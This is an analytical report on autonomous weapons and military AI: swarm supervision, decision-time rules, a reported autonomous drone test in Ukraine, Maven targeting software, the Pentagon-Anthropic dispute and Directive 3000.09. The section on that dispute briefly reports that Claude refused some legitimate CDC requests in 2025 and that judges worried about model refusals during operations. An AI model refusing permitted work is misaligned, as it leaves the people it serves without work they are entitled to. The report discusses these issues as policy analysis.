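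Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, measured the workload of the Raytheon team's swarm commanders. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset showing a model of the training town, and gave orders such as "surveil this building". A central program, the dispatcher, could pick suitable vehicles nearby. The Defense Post's *Single Operator Controls 130+ Drones at DARPA Exercise* explains that several drones would each cover part of the building, depending on their sensors. The team also wrote mission plans in advance, so the commander could send out dozens of vehicles with a single command.

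Wearable sensors tracked the commander's heart rate, breathing and posture, and an algorithm used these and other measurements to estimate workload every five seconds.

| Period | Vehicles | Commanders | Estimates showing overload |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All recorded shifts | Varied | One, except in the largest shift | 3% |
| Mass launch for visitors, first 35 minutes | 74 real vehicles launched | One | 16% |
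| Rest of the same shift | 103 launched, some simulated | One | 5% |
| Largest shift | 140 real and 50 simulated available, 110 launched | Two | None for the one commander measured |

Adams and colleagues concluded that one person can deploy a swarm of 100 robots on a realistic mission. The result shows that giving orders to groups of robots works. But the workload depends only partly on the number of vehicles. The longest overload of the trial lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. It happened with just 30 simulated vehicles, while the team was restarting the system because its wireless network kept failing.

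Choosing individual vehicles was also hard work. One commander reported feeling "red lined" when unable to trust the dispatcher and forced to name specific drones in every order. The commander once had to pick out simulated drones from real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew.

The trial was easier than combat in two ways. Both commanders had helped build the system and had been with the project since 2017. More importantly, coded tags stood in for enemies, bombs and civilians. The drones' software read each tag and looked up its meaning, so nobody had to judge whether a person in a doorway was a fighter. The researchers also could not measure visual workload, which one commander rated as the largest part of the job, so they estimated it from a model of a different task.

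The phrase "one operator" also leaves out many of the people involved. At Fort Campbell, others changed batteries, watched for accidents and walked through the launch area with a device that revived drones the exercise had put out of action. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes an OFFSET team with five separate roles, in which the commander planned the mission and a different person operated the swarm. Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm* reported that one operator had directed 130 real vehicles and 30 simulated ones, "as a collective, not as individuals". That fairly describes how the operator gave orders, but an army would need many more people to run such a swarm.

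Companies and governments have continued to develop ways for one operator to control many drones. In June 2026 the French company Thales was flight-testing a swarm under a single operator, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*. In November the Pentagon announced software that lets one operator control a mixed group of uncrewed systems, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026).

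At the front, however, a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike takes three to six people for one small attack drone, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper by Bondar and Mande, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

### A five-second window for each attack

Giving orders to groups of drones saves time because the operator does not have to think about each one. Requiring a person to approve each attack removes much of that saving.

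If the reconnaissance swarm finds 100 possible targets and armed drones are waiting nearby, one operator who takes five seconds for each decision needs eight minutes and 20 seconds without a pause. At 15 seconds each, the operator needs 25 minutes. The quadcopters at Fort Campbell could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes on a battery, so at the slower pace some of the armed drones would have to land before the operator reached their targets. Three operators could cut the time to eight minutes and 20 seconds. An army can therefore have people approve each target in a large attack if it provides enough operators.

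In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt. ARI reasoned that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding of a situation, and that more time keeps helping until about seven seconds. It described five seconds as a lower bound and "not optimal".

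The evidence for that number is thin. One of the two studies ARI cited tested how long drivers need to make sense of a traffic scene, which is simpler than deciding whether a truck is a lawful target. ARI also wrote that manual control means little in engagements of ten seconds or less, because the operator cannot take in a recommendation and override it, yet its own minimum is five seconds. It gave the Patriot shootdowns as examples of such short engagements, but the British inquiry found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and still made the wrong decision.

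The proposal also leaves a gap for swarms, because it sets a minimum time for each engagement but does not limit how many decisions one operator can face at once. If a hundred drones started five-second countdowns together, each would wait as long as the law required, but the operator would have only a twentieth of a second per target. To prevent this, the law would have to require five seconds of the operator's attention for each target, one after another. It should also say that a drone holds its fire if the operator does nothing. ARI seems to intend this, because it wants weapons that wait for approval to be the norm, but a delay before firing could arguably satisfy the proposal's wording.

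The exemption for urgent defence is sensible, since there may be only five seconds to stop a missile. But the exemption would presumably cover Patriot, so the rule would not have applied to the accidents that ARI cited to support it.

ARI accepted that time alone does not guarantee real oversight and that operators also need training and well-designed screens. The proposal would still do some good, because a legal minimum would make human approval the default and force commanders to justify each exception. It would matter most for attack drones that fly without a radio link. Operators cannot use a decision window on a drone they cannot contact, so a commander would need a waiver to launch one.

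### The reported test near Bakhmut

Ukraine may have used drones of that kind in 2024. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist about a test in which ten quadcopters flew to the front line and switched to a "Terminator mode", in which they attacked whatever their software found in a chosen area. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024.

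According to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, the drones sent back no video and had no communication link, and the company has not repeated the trial. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that human-piloted drones later flew over the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Kokhanovskyy concluded that the autonomous drones had killed the soldiers.

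Kokhanovskyy may well be right, but the public evidence comes almost entirely from him, and he has a commercial interest. Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage of an attack. Small Wars Journal reports that he wants those rules changed and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that needs a person only at the last step. Without video from the drones, it is also hard to rule out that something else killed the soldiers, because this part of the front was heavily contested.

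In InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), a Ukrainian commander said that his own pilots use only semi-autonomous drones and that people always make the key decisions. According to the same report, nobody has shown how well the fully autonomous drones in the test chose targets compared with human pilots. It is also unclear whether the ten drones, which were launched together, coordinated with one another, as they would have to do to count as a swarm.

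The CSIS paper, published the month after Kokhanovskyy's account, stated that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", where "edge" means on board the drone. This is mostly compatible with the reported test. A military fields a system when it issues it for regular use, and Kokhanovskyy described a single trial. CSIS also set a much higher standard. Its fully autonomous drone would receive only a goal, then plan its own route, navigate without GPS, find and identify the target, and choose how to strike it. In the Ukrainian test, people programmed the drones to fly to the front line and chose the area in which they would attack.

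The greater conflict is within the CSIS paper, which described Russia's V2U drone as the closest anyone had come to full autonomy but later stated that Russia was "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". Both statements can be true only if the second uses a weaker definition of full autonomy.

The lower standard matters more for weapons policy. If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, his drones selected and engaged targets without further intervention, so they meet the US definition of an autonomous weapon even though they would fail the CSIS test. A government that waited for CSIS's kind of autonomy before writing rules would miss weapons that can already kill without anyone approving the target.

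A Russian drone strike killed three civilians in July 2026. Investigators recovered a small Nvidia computer from the wreckage, along with recognition software that they could read because it was unencrypted (Katola, 2026, *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*). *AI Is Killing Autonomously* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that the drone was programmed to attack a type of target, propane tanks at a petrol station. It was flying without any link to an operator when it failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering, killing three civilians whom its launchers had not chosen as targets.

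People can also limit where a drone may attack. In September, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) described a demonstration in which a Swedish drone chose a target and bombed it, but the drone relied on a map drawn by a person. Such a map is useful if everything inside the line is a legitimate target. It gives much less protection in a town, or anywhere else that civilians can walk into the area after the drone has taken off.

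### Why an unarmed swarm matters for weapons policy

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons excludes unarmed platforms, such as reconnaissance swarms that carry only cameras, but what those swarms find can determine what others attack. The CSIS paper describes Ukrainian drones working in groups, in which some find targets while others bomb them or crash into them. It also recommends software that would let an Army reconnaissance drone direct a Navy munition that was closer to the target. In such a network, a mistaken label from an unarmed drone could be the main reason for a strike, especially if other software matches targets to weapons.

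Missed detections can be just as dangerous. Suppose the swarm's software spots 95 per cent of the people in an area with 20 civilians. If each detection is independent, the chance that the swarm misses at least one of them is about 64 per cent. A commander who sees an empty square on the map may approve an attack there, and the operator of the armed drone may have no other way to check whether anyone is there.

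The same software can also direct armed drones. In the ten-drone search, each drone marks what it finds on a shared map. An engineer could turn the search into an attack by arming the drones and changing that one rule so that they fly into certain objects instead. The rules for keeping apart, dividing up the area and replacing lost drones would still work.

OFFSET's robots moved from reconnaissance to attack within a single mission. In the first phase, they gathered information around the town. In later phases, they located an important target and "neutralised" it with simulated weapons they had carried from the start.

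In a more recent test, the American company Shield AI used its Hivemind software to coordinate a V-BAT drone, which relayed communications, with fast Hornet attack drones, according to InternetUA's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* (2026). The software reportedly changed the drones' courses and reassigned targets in flight without human intervention. This is the company's account of its own test, but it shows why it is hard to judge what a group of drones can do from one aircraft that carries no warhead.

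Treating every camera drone as a weapon would still be a mistake. Armies use them to inspect bridges and look for missing soldiers, and a full weapons review for each one would cause long delays for little benefit. Officials could require a review when a unit connects a swarm to a strike network or installs the swarm's software on armed drones. The review would need to test how often the swarm mislabels or misses people, and whether anyone checks its reports before a weapon is fired.

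## Maven and other targeting software

The Maven Smart System is software that US commanders use to find targets and plan strikes. It runs on ordinary computers, and its users see a map with menus. It is the best-known example of decision-support software, which gathers data and proposes targets, plans or actions for a person to approve. The data company Palantir built it around the object-finding software of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017.

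### From sensor data to a strike order

The Pentagon started Project Maven because it was collecting far more data than its analysts could use. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images. Staff also had to move information by hand between eight or nine systems before they could order a strike.

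Maven puts data from many sources on one map. By 2024, the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Computer-vision models search live video from drones and satellites and draw a yellow box around each possible target. When a user selects a box, the software proposes aircraft or other weapons that could attack it and ranks them by factors such as time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike from the same screen and watch the result.

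This is how Maven handles a target that a sensor has just found. A planned campaign has more stages. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes them, drawing on the journalist Shashank Joshi. The table combines the two accounts.

| Stage | What Maven does | What people do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set the task | Nothing | A commander asks for options |
| Find possible targets | Combines data and labels objects | Intelligence staff check labels, build a target list and list places not to strike, such as schools |
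| Match weapons to targets | Ranks the available weapons | A specialist called a weaponeer chooses |
| Review the law | Reportedly assesses the legal grounds | A lawyer advises the commander on the consequences |
| Decide and give orders | Displays options and passes on the order | The commander decides, and staff write the plan and the orders |
| Assess the damage | Shows video and helps to assess it | Staff judge whether the strike worked |

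The entry on legal grounds comes from a Guardian report relayed by The Decoder. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* does not explain how the software makes the assessment. Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target, according to Defense One. By the usual definition, this puts a human in the loop, and a planned campaign has several.

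Ukraine's Delta does a similar job but was developed closer to the front. A volunteer group called Aerorozvidka started it, and the government formally adopted it in 2023. Delta puts reports from drones, satellites, sensors and people on a shared map that troops can open on a phone or laptop, and carries live drone video. A crew that finds a vehicle may therefore see the same map as a unit that can attack it, without a large headquarters between them. Delta began as a way to share information, whereas Maven's public demonstrations have focused more on ranking weapons and sending the order. Outdated or false reports are dangerous in both systems, but Maven's users must also judge whether the ranking is sensible.

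### How software shapes a choice that a person makes

A commander who approves every target can still choose only from those the software displays. Suppose sensors pick up 300 possible military vehicles, and the software displays only the objects it rates at least 80 per cent likely to be one. The commander might then see 60 objects. Lowering the threshold to 60 per cent might raise that to 150, many of them tractors. Someone has to pick the threshold, probably long before the battle, and the commander may not know what it is.

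The order of the list matters too, because people start at the top and may run out of time. In this invented example, staff have given each of three targets a score out of ten for military value and another for risk to civilians.

| Target | Military value | Civilian risk | Rank by value alone | Rank by value minus risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missile launcher beside a clinic | 9 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
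| Radar on a hill | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Fuel depot outside a town | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A commander with time to approve one strike would probably attack the launcher under the first formula and the radar under the second. The commander makes the decision in both cases, but whoever wrote the formula strongly influences it.

Speed strengthens both effects, because a hurried commander has less time to check a label and automation bias makes quick approval more likely. The commander can still reject a target or send a drone for another look but, like the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, may see no reason to doubt what the screen shows. One proposal would count targeting software as a weapon, even though it fires nothing, because it influences lethal decisions in this way.

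### Maven in the war with Iran

On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a "program of record", a formal acquisition programme with its own place in the budget. The order also moved oversight of the system to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office. Feinberg set a deadline of 30 September, the end of the fiscal year, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have announced that it met the deadline.

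The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management system, according to CSIS. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) describes a further expansion of the Marine Corps' licences from 1 October. A system with this many users is hard to monitor as if it were one tool in one command centre, because logistics clerks and targeting officers can both have accounts.

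The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said American forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools", according to RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster. They struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, later said Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Maven suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to a Washington Post report relayed by The Decoder.

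One of the strikes hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 175 people. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had once belonged to the Iranian military base next door and was fenced off from it at some point between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency had apparently missed the change, so the school became a target.

Defense One concluded that Maven lets the targeting process run faster than people can check it. That is plausible, but the published findings do not establish it. The record was wrong for about a decade before the war, which is a failure of routine intelligence work, and planners using paper files could have copied the same error. The findings also do not show whether Maven proposed the school or a person took it from an older list. Speed probably removed the last opportunity to catch the mistake, since a planner with an afternoon for each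 target might have looked at a recent photograph and noticed a playground.

The case also shows the limits of testing the software alone. If the database lists a school as a military building, a program that retrieves, plots and ranks the entry correctly will still pass its tests.

### What the figures on speed and staffing measure

The claims about speed do not agree well. CSIS called 1,000 targets in a day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But experts told RTÉ that this number was roughly twice the scale of the "shock and awe" attack on Iraq in 2003, before Maven existed. If the second comparison is right, the earlier force could strike about 500 targets, so the tenfold figure must use a baseline far below the military's previous best. Neither comparison isolates the software's effect, because the number of targets struck in a day also depends on how many aircraft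 and missiles are within range and how many targets planners had listed before the war.

The staffing figure comes from exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. Using Maven, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the more than 2,000 staff who handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. However, this compares exercises with a war, and the larger staff may have had duties that the exercises left out.

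Such a saving could reduce the time available for checking each target. If 20 people had to handle 1,000 targets in a day, and each worked 12 hours on nothing else, a target would get about 14 minutes of one person's time. With the old cell of 2,000 people, it would get 24 hours. But Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, estimated that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time just collecting data, which would leave about 43 minutes to think about each target. On these very rough numbers, that is still three times as long as the smaller team would have. An army could use the time that Maven saves to check targets more carefully, but if it uses all of it to cut staff and strike more targets, it will check each target less than before.

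Much less is public about Maven's accuracy. CSIS wrote that Maven can speed up decisions without losing rigour or judgement, but it gave no error rate. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. Those figures are old for this technology and cover only one kind of object, so they are a poor guide to the system Central Command used in 2026.

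It would be much more informative to know how often people reject a target that the software proposes and how often an approved target turns out to be wrong. The Pentagon presumably has the data for at least one of these rates. A rejection rate close to zero could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is really checking, and telling which would require the error rate for approved targets.

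### What language models add

Large language models are the general-purpose text systems behind chatbots. Until the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Maven used the company's model, Claude, which reached classified networks through Palantir in late 2024. A language model lets an officer ask in plain English which units have moved since yesterday. It can also summarise thousands of computer-vision detections, such as trucks marked in images, to look for a pattern over time. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that such models also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action.

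Staffs also use this software for paperwork. One of Maven's tools answers questions about documents that users upload, and another helps officials apply the rules on sharing intelligence with allies. These uses attract less attention than target lists, but they may save a lot of time.

An anonymous official at the same agency credited language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision. If the two multiply, a task that once took 50 minutes would take one minute. CSIS took the official's account from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The account has no published method, so the figures are better read as an insider's impression than as a measurement.

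Sources also differ on how directly Claude was involved in choosing targets. Defense One described it as an add-on that coordinates Maven's other parts and does not directly recommend targets. The Washington Post reported that the combined system suggested hundreds of targets. Both accounts could be right if other components generated the list and Claude helped people search and understand it.

Even in that smaller role, a language model could affect a strike. Suppose a database entry reads "barracks, last confirmed 2013", and an officer asks for a summary of all military buildings in the area. If the summary says only "barracks", it matches the entry but omits the date, the one detail that would have prompted the officer to check. This error is harder to notice than a yellow box around a tractor, because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

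### A simulated test of a legal judgment

Proportionality is one of the hardest judgments in targeting. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the commander anticipates. There is no agreed way to weigh one against the other, so it is not obvious how software could help.

*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) presents a computer model of a planner and an AI system making this assessment together. In its invented scenario, a cyberattack would switch off a coastal city's air-defence servers for 60 minutes so that aircraft could get through. The attack might also cut hospital data links and disrupt shipping controls. The model tracks six quantities over a one-hour planning period, including the planner's expertise and trust in the AI, the AI's competence and the authority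 delegated to it.

Each quantity changes according to an equation. For the AI's authority, U, it is:

rate of change of U = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

With starting values of 0.40 for trust, 0.25 for shared awareness and 0.35 for uncertainty, this gives 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.0875, or 0.18. The AI's authority therefore rises at first, then falls later in the simulation when trust collapses. The overall proportionality score was positive for only 44 per cent of the hour. Maathuis and Cools treated this as failing the legal standard, so the planners would have to delay, redesign or abandon the attack.

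Maathuis and Cools concluded that the model was effective, partly because the AI lost authority under uncertainty, as military doctrine would require. But the minus sign in the equation guarantees that authority falls as uncertainty rises. No human planner or real AI system took part, and Maathuis and Cools set the starting values themselves. The scoring is also legally odd. In the model, the military advantage of the attack depends partly on how much authority the AI has, although disabling an air-defence network gives the same advantage however authority is divided. And a commander has to judge proportionality on the information available when deciding, so the share of an hour in which a score is positive has no legal meaning.

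The simulation helps show how trust, workload and delegation might affect one another, but it does not test whether AI improves legal judgments. Researchers could test this by giving military lawyers the same set of cases with and without the software, including some in which its advice is wrong, and comparing their answers with those of an expert panel.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

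Anthropic's terms for military users had always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those two. The facts that follow come largely from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which treats most of them as undisputed.

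Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February 2026 and gave them three days to agree. If they refused, he would label the company a "supply chain risk", a legal category Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. He also raised the possibility of instead declaring Anthropic essential to national security and compelling it to supply Claude without limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced the label. Claude was still in Maven when the attack on Iran began the next day.

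The Pentagon's central argument was that Congress and the president should decide how the armed forces fight because they, unlike a software company, answer to voters. Hegseth therefore would not let a supplier veto operations that the law allows. The argument has practical force because Claude was then the only such model in Maven, and a commander cannot stop mid-operation to negotiate terms of service. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic had proposed that the Pentagon call the company in real time to request exceptions. He also warned that Anthropic could disable or alter the model during a war.

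Anthropic's case on weapons was mainly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but said Claude could not yet be used safely in autonomous weapons. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* reports that he said such weapons might prove critical to national defence and offered to help with research to make them more reliable. On surveillance, he argued that "lawful" was too weak a limit because AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

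The courts have split. In August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She found that the company could not see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. That finding refutes most of Michael's warning about sabotage. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

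Anthropic was fighting a second label, issued under a different statute, in the federal appeals court in Washington. The court had earlier refused to suspend the label. It weighed one company's "relatively contained risk of financial harm" against judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 25 September, the court upheld the label by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that the majority found the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in operations. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did not cover a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly and honestly.

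The majority worried about refusals, a more modest and more credible concern than sabotage. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and a similar refusal could matter in a war. But Anthropic resolved the problem, and the Pentagon used a separate version with fewer restrictions.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). In September the Pentagon was already planning to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models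 by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). It has also signed agreements with OpenAI, Google and SpaceX.

### A contract in place of a rule

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons does not ban autonomous weapons, so Anthropic's clause set a limit that the government had not set for itself. A company can write such a clause in weeks, while a statute or treaty takes years. But the clause was weak as regulation. Judge Lin called it "purely contractual", because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. It bound only customers who used one company's model, and the largest of them could switch to another company's.

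The clause also did not restrict Maven. Anthropic objected to lethal autonomous warfare, but a person approves each target in Maven, so helping to plan thousands of strikes in Iran was apparently within the terms. Like most definitions of an autonomous weapon, the clause depended on whether a person approves each target. It did not address how long that person spends looking at the target or what information the software does not show.

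OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement hours after Hegseth's order. The agreement bars the use of OpenAI's technology to direct autonomous weapons, and the company says it will enforce this by keeping its models in data centres and off the weapons. Transformer considered this limit weak, because a model in a data centre can still do most of the work that leads to an attack while a small program on the drone handles the last few seconds. OpenAI also promises human approval of high-stakes decisions only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If the Pentagon relaxed its policy, the promise would cover fewer decisions, even with the contract unchanged.

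## The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons

The main American rule on deploying autonomous weapons is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It applies regardless of who supplies the software. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023.

The directive classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target, sets standards for design and testing, and requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before the military can use them. It does not ban any kind of weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that, contrary to a number of news reports, US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. A Pentagon official also misdescribed the directive in June 2026, claiming that under it "a human operator has always been in the loop", according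 to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The directive contains no such requirement, and much of it concerns weapons that can attack without an operator in the loop.

### Three kinds of weapon

Under the directive, an autonomous weapon system is one that can "select and engage targets" by itself once someone has activated it. Selecting a target means identifying a particular object or group of objects to attack.

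An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. A Patriot battery in automatic mode works this way. Such a weapon still counts as autonomous because it attacks if the operator does nothing.

A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The weapon itself may still find possible targets, show them to the operator, rank the ones selected, time the shot and steer to impact. Homing missiles that lock on after launch also qualify if crews follow procedures that make the seeker likely to find only the chosen targets when it switches on.

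The phrase "specific target group" limits how broadly an operator can define a target before the weapon counts as autonomous. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group but a model of tank is not, so a weapon programmed to attack any T-72 it detects is autonomous.

The directive defines autonomous weapons by what they can do, but semi-autonomous weapons by what they are intended to do. A drone that can choose its own targets, but whose crew have orders to approve each one, could meet both definitions. In Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan gave the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole attack alone. Anduril markets them as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision to attack.

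The approval rules resolve the overlap according to how a weapon is intended to operate. A semi-autonomous weapon avoids senior review if it has no mode in which it is *intended* to act autonomously, so how much scrutiny it gets can depend more on its manual than on its code. This guidance can change, as the Army's did for Patriot's automatic mode. The directive guards against this by forbidding commanders to use or modify a weapon outside its exempt role without specific approval.

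### What "appropriate" human judgment requires

The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any use of force. The Congressional Research Service explains that people must decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but need not control it by hand. A commander who checks that an area is free of civilians, then sends in an autonomous munition for 20 minutes, might meet the standard without seeing the target.

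The US government left "appropriate" undefined on purpose. In a 2018 paper that the Congressional Research Service quotes, it argued that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon, kind of warfare or function within a weapon. This is a good argument against one fixed rule. If a sailor had to approve each shot from a gun defending a ship, a volley of missiles could sink the ship before the sailor had finished. But a munition searching for trucks in a town could easily kill the wrong people if it were allowed to attack without such approval.

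Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that the drafters wanted the directive to adapt to new technologies. He was defending his own work, but he also thought Congress could help by writing into law that people have a central role in decisions about force. He does not seem to think a flexible policy is enough by itself.

Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version of the directive makes clear what an appropriate level of human judgment is or who will determine it. The objection about who decides is only partly right, because when a weapon needs senior review, named officials must verify that its design meets the standard. But the directive gives those officials no measure to apply, and they work for the department that wants the weapon. They also don't review exempt weapons. The Pentagon could keep most of the flexibility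 and still set a minimum for each type of weapon, with a stricter rule for munitions that search for vehicles than for guns that defend ships.

Other parts of the directive are more concrete. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for more input. Its controls must show trained operators which actions they must take and which the system will take. That requirement is directly relevant to the F/A-18 shootdown of 2003, in which an officer ordered launchers to "ready" without realising that this would also release one to fire.

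### Who approves an autonomous weapon

Unless an autonomous weapon is exempt, it needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Two of them are the same both times: the under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

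Before development, the officials can judge only a design and a set of plans. They have to verify that:

- the design allows appropriate human judgment and keeps attacks within the intended time and area
- the way the weapon selects and attacks targets takes account of the risk to everything else nearby
- there is a plan for realistic tests, including against an enemy who tries to interfere
- lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

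Before a weapon is fielded, reviewers need evidence from the finished weapon and its crews. Tests must show how it performs in realistic conditions, and engineers must have demonstrated that they can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. There must also be a system for monitoring changes in its surroundings, its input data and how people use it. Reviewing twice makes sense because the design reveals only some faults. A reviewer reading the design might have caught Patriot's overly broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles, but probably not the crews' habit of trusting the screen.

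Fielding means operational use, not tests, exercises or experiments, and the definition explicitly covers prototypes. An American unit therefore could not avoid review by sending a few prototypes to the front and calling it a trial, as a Ukrainian manufacturer reportedly did near Bakhmut.

There are four exemptions from this senior review:

- **Semi-autonomous weapons** with no mode in which they are intended to act as autonomous weapons.
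- **Defence of people**, in which an operator-supervised weapon intercepts urgent or massed attacks on a base with personnel, or on a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board.
- **Defence of deployed drones**, in which an operator-supervised weapon protects uncrewed vehicles or vessels.
- **Non-lethal, non-kinetic force**, such as jamming, when the target is equipment.

The two defensive exemptions also cover only attacks on equipment, which the directive calls "materiel". Patriot's automatic mode seems to fit the exemption for defending bases. The need for speed justifies that exemption, but it lets the kind of system that killed three allied aircrew in 2003 avoid the most senior check. Limiting such systems to attacking equipment would not have prevented those deaths, because both times the computer wrongly reported a missile.

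Exempt weapons must still undergo testing and legal review and meet the standard for human judgment. The Pentagon's acquisition rules must also require officials to record why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the three under secretaries or the vice chairman can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The waiver covers the approvals and the checks that go with them. As worded, it does not remove the separate requirements for testing and legal review. The directive does not define urgency or set an end date for waivers. Congress now requires the Pentagon to notify it of any waiver.

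Nobody outside the Pentagon can say how demanding the review is in practice. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, cited a 2019 congressional report according to which no weapon was known to have gone through it, and found no evidence that this had changed by March 2023. Perhaps no weapon needed the review, or perhaps developers avoided designs that would. Kahn's finding that some Pentagon leaders had treated the original directive as a barrier to autonomous weapons gives some support to the second explanation. Tan found no reports by July 2026 that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but also no official statement that it had not.

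### What the directive leaves out

The directive does not apply to:

- cyber capabilities, however autonomous
- unarmed platforms
- unguided munitions
- munitions that an operator guides by hand, for example by laser or wire
- mines
- unexploded ordnance
- autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems.

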